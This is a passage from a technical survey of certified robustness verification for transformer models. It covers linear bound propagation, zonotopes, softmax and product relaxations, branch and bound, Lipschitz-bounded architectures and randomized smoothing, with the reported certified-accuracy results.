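Using this maximum directly would multiply the number of linear pieces at every product. Replacing the ReLU with a line of slope $\alpha$ gives $(1 - \alpha)L_1 + \alpha L_2$, so choosing planes becomes choosing slopes. Setting every $\alpha$ to 0 gives the 2020 method.

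They tested two versions on ten models, with 140 verification tasks for each, all with one perturbed word in ℓ1. One version picks plane 1 or plane 2 by a rule like the one for ReLU, and the other optimizes $\alpha$. With six layers, the rule gave radii up to 1.8 times those of the 2020 method, compared with 3.6 times for optimization. On TinyBERT, a compressed version of BERT with four layers, the largest gain was a factor of about 2.7. The comparison doesn't include the 2024 blend, so it measures the benefit of optimizing the planes but doesn't establish an improvement over all earlier methods.

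In one task, the optimized version certified a smaller radius than the 2020 method. This can happen because the search starts from random values of $\alpha$ and may not find good ones. Starting at $\alpha = 0$ would avoid this, since the first bound would match the 2020 method's.

### Bounds for any network: auto_LiRPA

At first, researchers derived and programmed the bounds separately for each kind of network. In *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond*, Xu, Shi and colleagues (2020) automated this with a library called auto_LiRPA (LiRPA stands for linear relaxation based perturbation analysis).

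The library works much like software that computes gradients. It represents a network written in PyTorch, a common programming framework, as a graph of operations. Each type of operation needs only one rule for passing linear bounds to its inputs. The library applies these rules backward from the output, handling each value only after it has handled every operation that uses that value.

This order matters for the residual stream, where a vector $x$ reaches the next layer both directly and through the attention step. The program adds the coefficients from the two routes before it bounds $x$, so opposite effects can cancel. Xu, Shi and colleagues proved that the bounds hold for every input in the perturbation set if the rule for each operation is sound.

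A transformer trained normally on SST had a test accuracy of 82.0%. When one word in an input could be replaced by a listed synonym, interval arithmetic certified 0.6% of the test set, forward bounds 60.6% and mixed bounds 65.0%. With up to six replacements, mixed bounds certified 38.7%.

Even interval bounds can be useful if the network is trained to keep them tight. One transformer trained this way reached a certified accuracy of 76.9%, but the training lowered its ordinary accuracy to 78.7%. How loose the bounds are therefore depends on the network as well as the method.

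According to its documentation, auto_LiRPA now offers interval, forward, backward and mixed bounds, optimized slopes, and several ways to add constraints or split a problem into cases. *Certified Mechanistic Edits* (2026) uses it to certify claims about edits to a transformer with ordinary softmax and layer normalization. As a check, the researchers ran the same pipeline on a small ReLU network, where CROWN reproduced the true radius found by an exact solver. This supports the code's correctness but doesn't show that the bounds are tight for softmax. They had no exact answer for the transformer, so they compared each certified radius with the size of the smallest successful attack, and no radius exceeded it.

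### Why a failed certificate does not show fragility

Xu, Zhang and colleagues note that a negative lower bound is inconclusive, because the true margin may still be positive. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) explains that interval bounds, CROWN and α-CROWN are all incomplete in this sense.

In the example with the fixed slope of 1, the lower bound on the margin was −0.2, at $t = -1$. The network's actual margin at that point is 0.8. The −0.2 is a value of the linear lower bound, and no input produces that margin.

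For the three-layer model on Yelp, linear bounds proved that decisions were stable under changes to a word's vector up to an average distance of 0.072. Interval arithmetic stopped certifying the same model at an average radius of less than one billionth, so linear bounds reached about 100 million times as far. The failures of interval arithmetic beyond its radius therefore did not show that the model was fragile.

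Linear bounds can also fail to certify decisions that are robust. Shi, Jin and colleagues collected 300 cases from four small vision transformers, with an ℓ∞ radius of 1/255, in which CROWN with fixed slopes failed to certify the decision and an attack could not change it. Optimized bounds certified 22 of them. Letting the verifier also split each problem into subproblems raised the total to 242, so CROWN with fixed slopes had failed on at least that many robust decisions. The other 58 have neither a proof nor a counterexample.

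## Tighter relaxations and splitting into cases

Linear bounds are often loose because each step discards information, such as which quantities vary together or how softmax links the attention weights. Later verifiers recover some of this information, but most still use one relaxation for the whole perturbation set. Branch and bound instead splits the set into pieces small enough for a simple relaxation to work.

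### Zonotopes keep shared variables

Unlike interval arithmetic, a zonotope retains the fact that two numbers depend on the same perturbation. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) defines a zonotope as a center plus a list of directions, where a point may move along each direction by any multiple between −1 and 1. Every quantity in the network is then a constant plus multiples of shared variables $e_1, e_2, \dots$, each between −1 and 1.

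Suppose $x = 1 + 0.5e_1$ and $y = 1 - 0.5e_1$. Both lie between 0.5 and 1.5, so interval arithmetic puts their sum between 1 and 3. In the zonotope, the $e_1$ terms cancel, so the sum is exactly 2.

A zonotope cannot represent the product $xy = 1 - 0.25e_1^2$ exactly, because it contains a square. The square lies between 0 and 1, so a verifier can replace it with $0.5 + 0.5e_2$, which gives $0.875 - 0.125e_2$. This has the right range, 0.75 to 1, but $e_2$ is a new variable with no link to $e_1$. Adding $x$ to the product then gives an upper bound of 2.5, while the true maximum is 2.25. According to *Learning from Uncertain Data* (2024), zonotopes are exact for addition but not for multiplication. Polynomial zonotopes, which keep terms such as $e_1^2$, are exact for both, but their expressions get longer.

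Bonaert, Dimitrov and colleagues introduced zonotopes to transformer verification in 2021 with their verifier DeepT. An ordinary zonotope suits ℓ∞ perturbations because each variable has its own limit. DeepT also lets a group of variables share one ℓ1 or ℓ2 limit. Its reported radii were 28 times the earlier state of the art. However, Huang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification*, judge that DeepT is faster than backward linear bounds but can't verify more. Both can be true because the gain depends on which version of the linear bounds is the baseline.

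Errors build up with depth even when variables are shared. Zhang, Huang and colleagues passed zonotope-based sets layer by layer through a small, synthetic four-layer transformer. At a radius of 0.005, the share of one type of claim that they could certify fell to 12.5% at layer 2 and to zero at layer 3. At a radius of 0.01, it was zero at layer 2.

### One bound for the whole softmax

The linear bounds of 2020 handle the exponential, sum, reciprocal and final product of softmax separately, and can allow attention weights above 1. In 2023, Wei, Wu and colleagues published bounds that treat softmax as one operation, and auto_LiRPA now uses them by default.

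One way to construct such a bound starts from the logarithm of the weight:

$$a_j = e^{t_j}, \qquad t_j = s_j - \ln \sum_l e^{s_l}.$$

The verifier first computes the exact range of $a_j$ from the score intervals. Over that range, the straight line joining the endpoints of the exponential is an upper bound on it. This bound is concave in the scores because $t_j$ is, so any tangent plane to it is a linear upper bound on the weight.

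In the two-word example, one score is 0 and the other can rise from 0 to 1. The step-by-step linear bounds allowed a weight of 1.290 for the second word, but the true maximum is 0.731. A tangent taken at a score of 0.5 never exceeds 0.748.

The attention weights also have to sum to 1. *STR-Cert* (Shao, Fesser and Kwiatkowska, 2024) builds this constraint into the linear bounds by rewriting the weight with the widest range as 1 minus the sum of the others. The bounds then reflect that one word can gain attention only if others lose it. In the paper's tests on models that read text in images, this change never reduced the share of inputs certified.

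*Vertex-Softmax* tightens the bound on a margin as far as possible by finding the lowest weighted average that the score ranges allow, given how much each word contributes to the margin. Suppose three words contribute 0, 1 and 3, and each score can lie anywhere between 0 and 1. Bounding each weight separately gives an average of at least 0.621. Also requiring the weights to sum to 1 raises this bound to 0.735. The true minimum is 0.848, which occurs when the word contributing 0 has its highest score and the other two have their lowest.

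The sorting method described earlier for scores in separate intervals finds this minimum exactly. The verifier built on it uses a CROWN-style pass to obtain the score intervals and the lowest contribution of each word, then applies the sorting step. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi tested it on small attention models that classify handwritten digits, with square image patches in place of words. The table gives the share of correctly classified images that were certified.

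| Task | Patches | ℓ∞ radius | CROWN | With exact softmax step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 16 | 0.02 | 73.8% | 91.6% |
| 0 or 1 | 16 | 0.03 | 20.3% | 77.8% |
| 0 or 1 | 16 | 0.05 | 0.2% | 26.0% |
| 0 or 1 | 49 | 0.03 | 46.5% | 92.5% |
| All ten digits | 16 | 0.02 | 3.3% | 12.9% |
| All ten digits | 16 | 0.03 | 0.1% | 1.2% |

The gains shrink when a feed-forward layer follows the attention. For one such block, trained on pictures of clothing, taking the better of the two bounds for each competing class raised certified accuracy at a radius of 0.02 from 5.6% to 14.0%.

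In a separate test on synthetic score intervals, the exact step certified 18.0% of cases with four words, compared with 12.8% for the 2023 bounds. With 32 or more words, neither method certified any cases, although the exact step still gave tighter lower bounds.

No bound based only on separate score intervals can be tighter, so a tighter bound requires either narrower intervals or linking scores to values.

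### Tuning the bounds on products

Tighter score intervals come mostly from tighter bounds on the products of queries and keys. Liu and colleagues blend two pairs of planes for each product and search for the best proportions, which gave radii up to 3.6 times those of the 2020 method on six-layer models. On SST, however, finding a radius for a six-layer model took 974 seconds on average, compared with 11 seconds for the 2020 method and 13 seconds for a version that picks one of the two planes by a fixed rule. In one example that started from random proportions, the search needed about 600 steps to beat the 2020 bound and was still improving after that.

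Since the softmax bounds and the product bounds remove different errors, a verifier can use both. Liu and colleagues tested this on one three-layer model at one fixed radius. Relative to the size of the original bound, the 2023 softmax bounds raised the lower bound on the margin by an average of 1.2%, the blended planes by 0.5%, and the two together by 1.6%. These gains are small, and the experiment didn't measure their effect on the certified radius.

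Huang and colleagues also optimize blended planes and compare them with planes tangent to a curved bound. To see the difference, let $m_x$ be the midpoint of the range of $x$ and $\epsilon_x$ half its width, and define $m_y$ and $\epsilon_y$ in the same way. With $p = (x - m_x)/\epsilon_x$ and $q = (y - m_y)/\epsilon_y$, both between −1 and 1, the product $xy$ is a linear function plus $\epsilon_x \epsilon_y\, pq$. Only $pq$ needs a bound. The blended planes give

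$$pq \;\ge\; \alpha(p + q) - 1, \qquad -1 \le \alpha \le 1.$$

The curved bound is

$$pq \;\ge\; \tfrac{1}{2}(p + q)^2 - 1,$$

which holds because $p^2 + q^2$ is at most 2. It has the smallest average gap of any convex quadratic lower bound, two thirds of the gap of the planes. A verifier that works with linear functions still has to replace it with a tangent plane, and the tangent at $p + q = \alpha$ is

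$$pq \;\ge\; \alpha(p + q) - \tfrac{1}{2}\alpha^2 - 1.$$

This is the blended plane lowered by $\alpha^2/2$. Tangents can be steeper than any blended plane, but these steeper tangents never rise above the blended plane with $\alpha = 1$ or $\alpha = -1$. For a single product, the simpler blended planes are therefore at least as good.

The experiments support this. Huang and colleagues trained models with one to three layers, four attention heads and vectors of 256 numbers, and perturbed one word at a time in 60 cases from Yelp and 50 from SST. The table shows average certified ℓ2 radii.

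| Data | Layers | 2020 planes | Tangent planes | Blended planes | Gain from blending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 1 | 0.3065 | 0.3179 | 0.3232 | 5.4% |
| Yelp | 2 | 0.2109 | 0.2108 | 0.2213 | 4.9% |
| Yelp | 3 | 0.1300 | 0.1356 | 0.1415 | 8.8% |
| SST | 1 | 0.4657 | 0.4306 | 0.4680 | 0.5% |
| SST | 2 | 0.3291 | 0.3351 | 0.3362 | 2.2% |
| SST | 3 | 0.2706 | 0.2728 | 0.2786 | 3.0% |

Blending also had the highest average in ℓ1 and ℓ∞. The tangent planes still gave the largest radius in some cases, including 20 of the 60 for the one-layer Yelp model in ℓ2. This is probably because neither search is guaranteed to find its best setting. One check of a three-layer model took up to 100 seconds with optimization and up to 21 seconds without.

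The factor of 3.6 was the largest gain in any single task, on models twice as deep, so it is not directly comparable with these average gains of a few percent.

### Coupling where a head attends with what it reads

The error of bounds that use separate intervals shrinks only in proportion to the perturbation. Ataei shows this with a key that moves along a line, so that its score rises as its value falls. Separate intervals pair the highest weight with the highest value, which never occur together. The head's output also moves in proportion to the perturbation, so the error stays a fixed fraction of that movement however small the perturbation is.

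The remedy in Ataei's conic relaxation is to treat attention weights and token perturbations together. The output of a head contains products of weights $a_j$ and perturbations $u_j$, and the scores contain products of the query's perturbation with each key's. The relaxation introduces a new variable for every such product. If $\xi$ lists all the weights and perturbations, and $Y$ stands for the table of their products, the relaxation requires that

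$$X = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & \xi^\top \\ \xi & Y \end{pmatrix}$$

be positive semidefinite, meaning that $v^\top X v \ge 0$ for every vector $v$. For a single number $\xi$, this says that $Y$ is at least $\xi^2$. True products always satisfy the requirement, so the bound is sound, and many impossible combinations of weights and values violate it. Scores and outputs are linear in $X$, which makes the problem convex.

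Softmax enters through $a_j = e^{t_j}$, with $t_j$ as before. The condition $a_j \ge e^{t_j}$ is convex, and the solver can handle it exactly. The opposite condition isn't, so the relaxation replaces the exponential with the straight line between its endpoints. If $t_j$ ranges over an interval of width $w$ and the weight is at most $a_j^{\mathrm{hi}}$, the line is too high by at most

$$\frac{a_j^{\mathrm{hi}}\, w^2}{8}.$$

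For a weight of at most 0.5, that is about 0.0025 when $w$ is 0.2 and 0.0006 when it is 0.1. The errors in the products of query and key perturbations and in the products of weights and perturbations also fall with the square of the perturbation size. Halving the perturbation therefore cuts the bound on the total error to about a quarter but only halves the output's movement. Ataei proves that the relaxation cannot achieve a better rate.

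The proof also shows why some heads are easier than others. Inflating a key's weight can raise the output only if the key's value is above the head's average. In GPT-2, much of the slack belongs to keys with small weights and low values, where it has little effect on the output bound.

Ataei compared the relaxation with CROWN and α-CROWN on all 144 heads of GPT-2 small, using five prompts of 19 to 22 tokens. Each normalized token could move within a ball whose radius was a fixed share of the token's length. Each method bounded the output of one head at the fifth position of the prompt, in the direction of its original output. The table gives the median overestimate as a fraction of how far the output can move.

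| Query | Radius, share of token length | Separate intervals | CROWN | α-CROWN | Conic relaxation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| fixed | 0.2% | 0.172 | 0.020 | 0.016 | 0.0039 |
| fixed | 2% | 0.215 | 0.255 | 0.199 | 0.048 |
| varying | 0.1% | 0.205 | 0.083 | 0.072 | 0.0093 |
| varying | 0.5% | 0.233 | 0.636 | 0.527 | 0.048 |
| varying | 1% | 0.269 | 2.17 | 1.72 | 0.098 |

The conic bound was tighter than CROWN and α-CROWN in all 5,760 comparisons, typically by a factor of 4 to 20. Ataei measured the overestimates against the exact worst case when the query was fixed, and against the best attack found when the query varied. For varying queries, the true errors may therefore be smaller than those in the table.

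CROWN's error also falls roughly with the square of the radius in these tests, though nobody has proved this in general. The error starts higher and grows quickly once the query varies. At a radius of 1%, CROWN overestimates by more than twice the output's full range of movement, and the simple bound from separate intervals is tighter. The image experiments fit this pattern, since the exact softmax step helped most at radii where CROWN certified few images. Running α-CROWN for up to 500 steps instead of 20 changed the median comparison by less than 0.1%.

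The extra accuracy takes far more computation. CROWN took 0.01 to 0.02 seconds per case and α-CROWN 0.2 to 0.7 seconds. The conic relaxation took a median of 10 seconds with a fixed query and 22 seconds with a varying one, including a correction for solver error. With a varying query, the time rose to 115 seconds for nine tokens and 382 seconds for thirteen. At that rate, bounding all 144 heads in a thirteen-token context one after another would take about 15 hours for a single direction and radius.

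The quadratic rate also helps only for small perturbations. In GPT-2, the scores are so sensitive that the bounds are accurate only for perturbations up to about 0.4% of a token vector's length. At a radius of 1%, the median overestimate across contexts of five, nine and thirteen tokens was 13.5% of the output's movement. All of these bounds apply to a single head and assume a given ball around its input vectors.

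### The price of bounding operations separately

Ataei also proves that better slopes can't close the gap. A straight line that never falls below $z^2$ between $-\rho$ and $\rho$ must be at least $\rho^2$ at both ends. Whatever its slope, its value in the middle is the average of its values at the ends, so it is at least $\rho^2$ there too, where $z^2$ is zero.

With many squares, these errors add up. In a disc of radius 1, the sum $x^2 + y^2$ is at most 1. Bounding each square separately gives a limit of 2 for the sum, as if both squares could equal 1 at the same point.

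Layer normalization contains a sum of this kind in its variance. If a vector with $d$ entries moves by $\delta$ within an ℓ2 ball of radius $\rho$, the curved part of the change in variance is

$$\frac{\|\delta - \bar\delta\|_2^2}{d} \;\le\; \frac{\rho^2}{d}.$$

Taken alone, the square of each centred entry can be as large as $\rho^2 (d-1)/d$. Averaging these $d$ maxima also gives $\rho^2 (d-1)/d$, which is $d - 1$ times the true maximum of the average. For GPT-2 small, which has 768 entries, this factor is 767.

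The result applies to the nonlinear part of a computation, for any method that bounds one operation at a time with linear functions. Such bounds can represent the linear part exactly. CROWN may be only 4 to 20 times looser on a single head because a large part of that computation is linear.

To test the prediction on whole blocks, Ataei perturbed one token at the input of a GPT-2 block and isolated the curved part of the block's effect on a head in the next block. Adding separate maxima should overestimate this part by a factor of 33 to 722, with a median of 140. At relative radii of up to 0.1%, CROWN's bound was 1.26 to 2.34 times larger still. Most of the predicted overestimate came from the activation function in the feed-forward layer and from the products of attention weights and values.

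In the earlier formula that combines a gradient with a bound on curvature, overestimating the curved part by a factor of 140 shrinks the radius by a factor of about 12 if the gradient is zero, and hardly at all if the gradient dominates.

### Branch and bound with attention

Splitting the perturbation set is another way to reduce the same error, since the gap in a bound on a product shrinks quickly as the ranges narrow. Suppose the margin is $1.2 - xy$, with $x = 1 + t$, $y = 1 - t$ and $t$ between −1 and 2. The margin equals $0.2 + t^2$, so the decision is robust, but the linear bound on the whole interval is far below zero even with the best blend of planes.

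| Range of $t$ | Lower bound on the margin | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| −1 to 2 | −1.8 | split at 0.5 |
| 0.5 to 2 | 0.45 | proved |
| −1 to 0.5 | −0.3 | split at −0.25 |
| −1 to −0.25 | 0.26 | proved |
| −0.25 to 0.5 | 0.075 | proved |

Two splits are enough to certify the decision. In harder cases a verifier may have to split the same quantity many times, because a product stays curved on every piece.

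Splitting the input in this way is impractical when it has hundreds of coordinates. Shi, Jin and colleagues' method, GenBaB, instead splits the ranges of values computed inside the network. It handles any function for which linear bounds exist, including the products and divisions in attention. As with ReLU networks, the program drops every case with a positive bound and keeps splitting the others until none are left or time runs out. It bounds many cases in parallel on a graphics processor.

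The method uses a multiplier $\beta \ge 0$ to make a split affect the bound on the margin. In the case where an internal number $z$ is at most $p$, the term $\beta(z - p)$ is never positive. Adding it to the margin cannot raise it, so a lower bound on the sum is also a lower bound on the margin in that case. The program searches for the $\beta$ that gives the highest bound.

For ReLU, the natural place to split is zero. Other functions have no such point, and the middle of the range is often a poor choice. Shi, Jin and colleagues precompute, for many possible ranges, the split point that leaves the least space between the upper and lower linear bounds on the two parts. They store these points in a table, which they need to build only once per model.

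Which number the program splits also matters. A transformer has thousands of candidates, and computing a full new bound for each would take too long, so the program estimates the improvement from linear bounds it has already computed. One split can also tighten several operations at once, since an entry of a key vector is multiplied by entries of the query vectors at many positions.

GenBaB is the method behind the rise from 22 to 242 certified cases on the small vision transformers.

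Splitting also improves the conic relaxation. Ataei divides the range of one key's score and solves the relaxation on each half. For one prompt and a radius of 1%, 24 solves per head reduced the median gap between the proved bound and the best attack from 8.7% to 2.0% of the output's range of movement. Enough splits remove the whole error when the query is fixed, but when it varies, part of the error comes from the products of query and key perturbations, and splitting the scores isn't guaranteed to remove that part.

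### The competition and the largest verified models

GenBaB is part of α,β-CROWN, which came first in the 2026 competition and entered all of its benchmarks, including the one with two vision transformers. The winning team ran α,β-CROWN on a machine with one 24-gigabyte graphics processor. Ladner and colleagues report that a benchmark's time limits may total at most six hours. If a run covers all 200 selected images, the average limit is at most 108 seconds per image. Ataei's relaxation, run on ordinary processors, could use up that time on a single attention head.

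When a verifier fails on one of these images, it may be unclear whether the decision is robust. *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (2026) uses test networks that are robust by construction, so any "unknown" result is the verifier's failure. Some of these networks use softmax attention. In those, the highest-scoring position in each row of attention stays the same throughout the perturbation set, and a separate calculation limits how far the output of attention can move. The original margin is large enough that this movement cannot change the decision.

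The largest experiment in which every input coordinate could change used a five-layer vision transformer with about 700,000 parameters. Shao and colleagues trained it to read words in photographs and to resist attacks. They used the first 200 images it read correctly from each of six test sets. A certificate requires every predicted character to stay the same.

| ℓ∞ radius | Certified, hardest test set | Certified, easiest test set |
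|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 95.5% | 98.5% |
| 0.003 | 58.5% | 87.0% |
| 0.005 | 41.0% | 74.5% |
| 0.01 | 11.5% | 41.5% |

Each image took 14 seconds on average. The published, pre-trained versions of the same design were too large for the method.

Verifiers can handle larger models when only one word can change. The layers of Liu and colleagues' six-layer sentiment classifiers have about 9.4 million weights, excluding embeddings. Their normalization does not divide by the standard deviation, which makes them easier to verify than standard transformers. The conic bounds for GPT-2 small, which has about 124 million parameters, cover one head at a time.

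## Radii from Lipschitz constants and from added noise

Relaxation-based verifiers bound the effect of a perturbation on every operation in a network, and the errors in these bounds build up with depth. A Lipschitz constant replaces them with a single number that limits how fast the logits can change with the input. Randomized smoothing runs the network on many noisy copies of an input and takes a vote, without analyzing the network itself.

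### From a constant to a radius

A network has Lipschitz constant $L$ in ℓ2 if moving the input never moves the logit vector more than $L$ times as far:

$$\|\ell(x+\delta) - \ell(x)\|_2 \le L\,\|\delta\|_2.$$

The margin over a competitor $t$ is the dot product of the logit vector with a vector that has 1 in position $y$, −1 in position $t$ and zeros elsewhere. That vector has length $\sqrt 2$, so the margin can fall by at most $\sqrt 2\,L\,\|\delta\|_2$. If $m$ is the margin over the runner-up, no perturbation smaller than

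$$\rho = \frac{m}{\sqrt 2\, L}$$

can change the decision. With a margin of 2 and $L = 10$, the certified radius is 2/14.14, or about 0.141. Letting each of the two logits move by 10 per unit would give only 2/20 = 0.1. But the whole logit vector can move by only 10, so in the worst case the chosen logit falls by 7.07 while the competitor's rises by 7.07.

For other norms, Brau and colleagues replace $\sqrt 2$ with $2^{1/q}$, which is 2 for ℓ∞ and 1 for ℓ1. The same limit applies to every competing class, so checking the runner-up is enough here. Once $L$ is known, computing each radius takes a single run of the network. A Lipschitz constant for the early layers alone also converts a radius at a hidden layer into one at the input.

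A network with a large margin can still have a small certified radius if its Lipschitz constant is large. Brau and colleagues plot the margin of an ordinary image classifier around one picture. The margin is 10.2 at the picture and falls to zero about 0.07 away, so any valid constant for that network is at least 103. A network built to have a constant of 1 has a certified radius of 0.24 on the same picture, which requires a margin of only 0.34.

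### Why dot-product attention has no global constant

In 2021, Hyunjik Kim, George Papamakarios and Andriy Mnih proved that dot-product attention has no Lipschitz constant that holds for all inputs, because it computes its scores by multiplying one part of the input by another.

Three tokens are enough to show the problem. Let each token be a single number, with values $t$, $s$ and $-s$, and let all the weight matrices equal 1. The output at the first position is

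$$y = \frac{t\,e^{t^2} + s\,e^{ts} - s\,e^{-ts}}{e^{t^2} + e^{ts} + e^{-ts}}.$$

At $t = 0$, the slope of $y$ with respect to $t$ is $(1 + 2s^2)/3$, which is 3 for $s = 2$, 67 for $s = 10$ and 6,667 for $s = 100$. Raising $t$ moves attention from $-s$ to $s$ at a rate proportional to $s$, and the values that receive this attention are also of size $s$, so the effect grows with $s^2$. No finite $L$ holds for every $s$. The slope is unbounded even with three tokens, although one passage in the review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) attributes the lack of a finite $L$ to unlimited sequence length.

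*Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) points out that real inputs are bounded. Attention does have a finite Lipschitz constant when its inputs are confined to a ball, and layer normalization limits the length of the vectors that attention receives. But near a vector whose entries are all equal, layer normalization divides by $\sqrt{\epsilon_{\mathrm{LN}}}$, so with $\epsilon_{\mathrm{LN}} = 10^{-6}$ it makes a small perturbation up to 1,000 times as large. A constant that holds only near one input can be much smaller, but it certifies nothing outside that region.

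Another solution is to replace the dot product in attention with the negative squared distance between query and key, as Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih did. In the example, the score for a token $x_j$ becomes $-(t - x_j)^2$. Distant tokens get almost no attention, and the slope at $t = 0$ stays below 1.65 for every $s$. According to *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, the Lipschitz constant of this ℓ2 attention no longer depends on the size of the input but still depends on the sequence length.

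LipsFormer, a 2023 vision transformer, uses the cosine of the angle between query and key, which can't exceed 1, and a normalization that subtracts the mean without dividing by the standard deviation. *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Constants* (2025) keeps the dot product but rescales attention. It proves that the Lipschitz constant of this attention is at most $\max(1, \|v\|\max(\|q\|, \|k\|))$, where $q$, $k$ and $v$ are the queries, keys and values. This bound is 1 if they all have norm 1, and it rises with their size.

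### Why products of layer constants are loose

Gupta and Verma (2023) note in *CertViT* that finding the smallest valid Lipschitz constant of a network is NP-hard. Programs therefore usually multiply the constants of the layers instead. For a linear layer, the constant is the largest factor by which the layer can stretch a vector.

The product of the layers' Lipschitz constants is a tight bound only if each layer stretches most in the direction that the earlier layers stretched most. Suppose one layer multiplies the first coordinate by 10 and the second by 0.1, and the next layer does the reverse. Each layer has a constant of 10, so the product is 100, but together they leave every vector unchanged and the true constant is 1. For a margin of 2, using the product gives a certified radius of 0.014 instead of 1.41.

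Residual connections make this worse. A layer that computes $x + f(x)$ has a Lipschitz constant of up to $1 + L_f$, where $L_f$ is the constant of $f$. GPT-2 small has 24 such additions, so even if every $f$ had a constant of 1, the bound for the whole network would be $2^{24}$, or about 17 million. Dividing each $f(x)$ by 24 before adding it would reduce the bound to about 2.7. LipsFormer also weights its residual connections.

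Activation functions also raise the bound. The slope of GELU, the activation in GPT-2's feed-forward layers, peaks at about 1.13. The product includes that peak once for each of the twelve layers, which multiplies the bound by 4.3, even though few neurons are near the peak for any given input.

### Certified accuracy of Lipschitz-bounded transformers

Gupta and Verma tried to certify already trained vision transformers. They replaced dot-product attention with ℓ2 attention, then adjusted each layer separately by alternating between two steps. The first shrinks every weight toward zero to lower the layer's Lipschitz constant. The second moves the weights back far enough to keep the layer's outputs on training images close to the originals. A final round of training recovers some of the lost accuracy.

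*LipShiFT* (Menon, Franco and Günnemann, 2025) avoids attention. Its network mixes information by shifting some of the numbers at each position to neighboring positions. Shifting doesn't lengthen a vector, so this step has a Lipschitz constant of 1. The network also replaces GELU with a function that sorts pairs of numbers, which has a constant of 1 too. The training loss encourages the correct class's score to exceed every other class's score by the margin that a certificate requires.

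The table gives certified accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 36/255, or 0.141, with ordinary accuracy in parentheses. For a CIFAR image, which has 3,072 numbers, this radius corresponds to changing every number by about two thirds of a step on a 255-step brightness scale. The last column shows a convolutional network with a bounded constant. All figures come from Menon and colleagues' comparison.

| Test set | CertViT | LipShiFT | Convolutional network |
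|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 33.1% (75.1%) | 65.2% (73.6%) | 78.1% (87.0%) |
| CIFAR-100 | 9.1% (46.2%) | 35.8% (44.5%) | 50.1% (62.1%) |
| Tiny ImageNet | 2.3% (36.3%) | 28.1% (36.2%) | 37.0% (48.4%) |

CertViT loses most of its accuracy when predictions must be certified as well as correct. The gap between it and LipShiFT can't be attributed to attention alone, because LipShiFT was also trained for large certified margins from the start, while CertViT began with ordinary weights.

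The LipShiFT figures may be too high. The network is trained with dropout, which sets randomly chosen activations to zero. Dropout is off when the network classifies test images, but Menon and colleagues still multiply the Lipschitz constant by one minus the dropout rate to compensate for dropout's effect on training. They don't prove that the smaller constant is valid, and PyTorch, the framework they used, leaves activations at full size when dropout is off. If the scaling is wrong, it makes the radii 11% too large at a dropout rate of 0.1 and 2.5 times their correct size at 0.6. In their tests, the rate of 0.6 gave the lowest ordinary accuracy and the highest certified accuracy, which they attribute to this scaling.

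The constants are large. The CIFAR-10 model in the table has a constant of 427, so by the formula above an image needs a margin of about 85. Doubling all the logits doubles both the constant and the margin and leaves the radius unchanged, so a large constant is not in itself a weakness.

Brau and colleagues conclude in their 2026 tutorial that nobody has certified a transformer at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks, and that researchers use Lipschitz-bounded transformers more to stabilize training than to certify robustness. LipNeXt, a 2026 design, scales Lipschitz-based certification to models with billions of parameters, but it uses shifts instead of attention.

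### Voting over noisy copies

The smoothed classifier takes a vote of some classifier $f$ over copies of the input, with Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ in every coordinate. Let $p_A$ be the share of noisy copies that get the winning class and $p_B$ the share that get the second most common class. In 2019, Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved that the smoothed decision can't change within an ℓ2 distance of

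$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ turns a probability into a position on the standard bell curve. For example, $\Phi^{-1}(0.9)$ is 1.28, because 90% of the curve lies below 1.28. If only $p_A$ is known, $p_B$ could be as large as $1 - p_A$, and the formula becomes $R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$. With $\sigma = 0.5$ and a majority of 0.9, the radius is 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64. If the second class is known to get only 5% of the copies, the radius rises to 0.73.

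Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, derive this result by looking for the worst classifier that fits the observed share. Suppose an adversary moves the input by a distance $d$. The cloud of noisy copies moves with it, so some points become more likely and others less. The worst classifier assigns the winning class to the points that lose the most probability relative to what they had. For Gaussian noise, these points fill a half-space, the region on one side of a flat boundary perpendicular to the move. The boundary lies $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$ from the original input, and after the move the winning class keeps a share of

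$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \frac{d}{\sigma}\right).$$

In the example, a move of 0.3 can lower the share from 0.9 to 0.75, and a move of 0.64 can lower it to 0.5.

The radius is tight in the sense that no larger ℓ2 radius holds for every classifier that assigns the winning class to 90% of the copies. The half-space classifier does so, and its smoothed decision changes just beyond 0.64.

For a particular classifier, the smoothed decision may be far more stable than the formula guarantees. Suppose $f$ returns the wrong class on tiny specks that are spread evenly through space and fill 10% of it. The share is then about 0.9 everywhere, so the smoothed decision never changes and its true radius is infinite, but the formula still gives 0.64. The certificate doesn't cover $f$ itself, whose true radius is tiny because every input is very close to a speck.

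Smoothing is closely related to the Lipschitz method. Brau and colleagues note that $\Phi^{-1}$ of the share is a score with Lipschitz constant $1/\sigma$, whatever the original classifier. In the example, the score is 1.28 and the constant is 2, so the input must move at least 0.64 before the score reaches zero. Averaging over noise therefore gives a Lipschitz constant even when the classifier uses dot-product attention, which has none.

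### Confidence and the number of copies

The shares are averages over infinitely many noisy copies, so a program has to estimate them from a sample. If 900 of 1,000 copies get the winning class, a standard bound puts the true share at 0.875 or more with 99% confidence. The radius in the example then falls from 0.64 to 0.58. For any given input, there is up to a 1% chance that the sample was misleading and the stated radius is too large.

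The sample size limits the radius even when the vote is unanimous. With $\sigma = 0.5$ and 99% confidence, the largest radius that can be certified is 1.30 with 1,000 copies and 2.22 with a million.

More noise gives a larger radius for the same vote but makes the inputs harder to classify. Noise with $\sigma = 0.5$ on a vector of 768 numbers has a typical length of 13.9, about 22 times the radius of 0.64. The network has to keep assigning the same class to noisy inputs much further from the original input than the perturbations the certificate covers.

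### Smoothing over tokens

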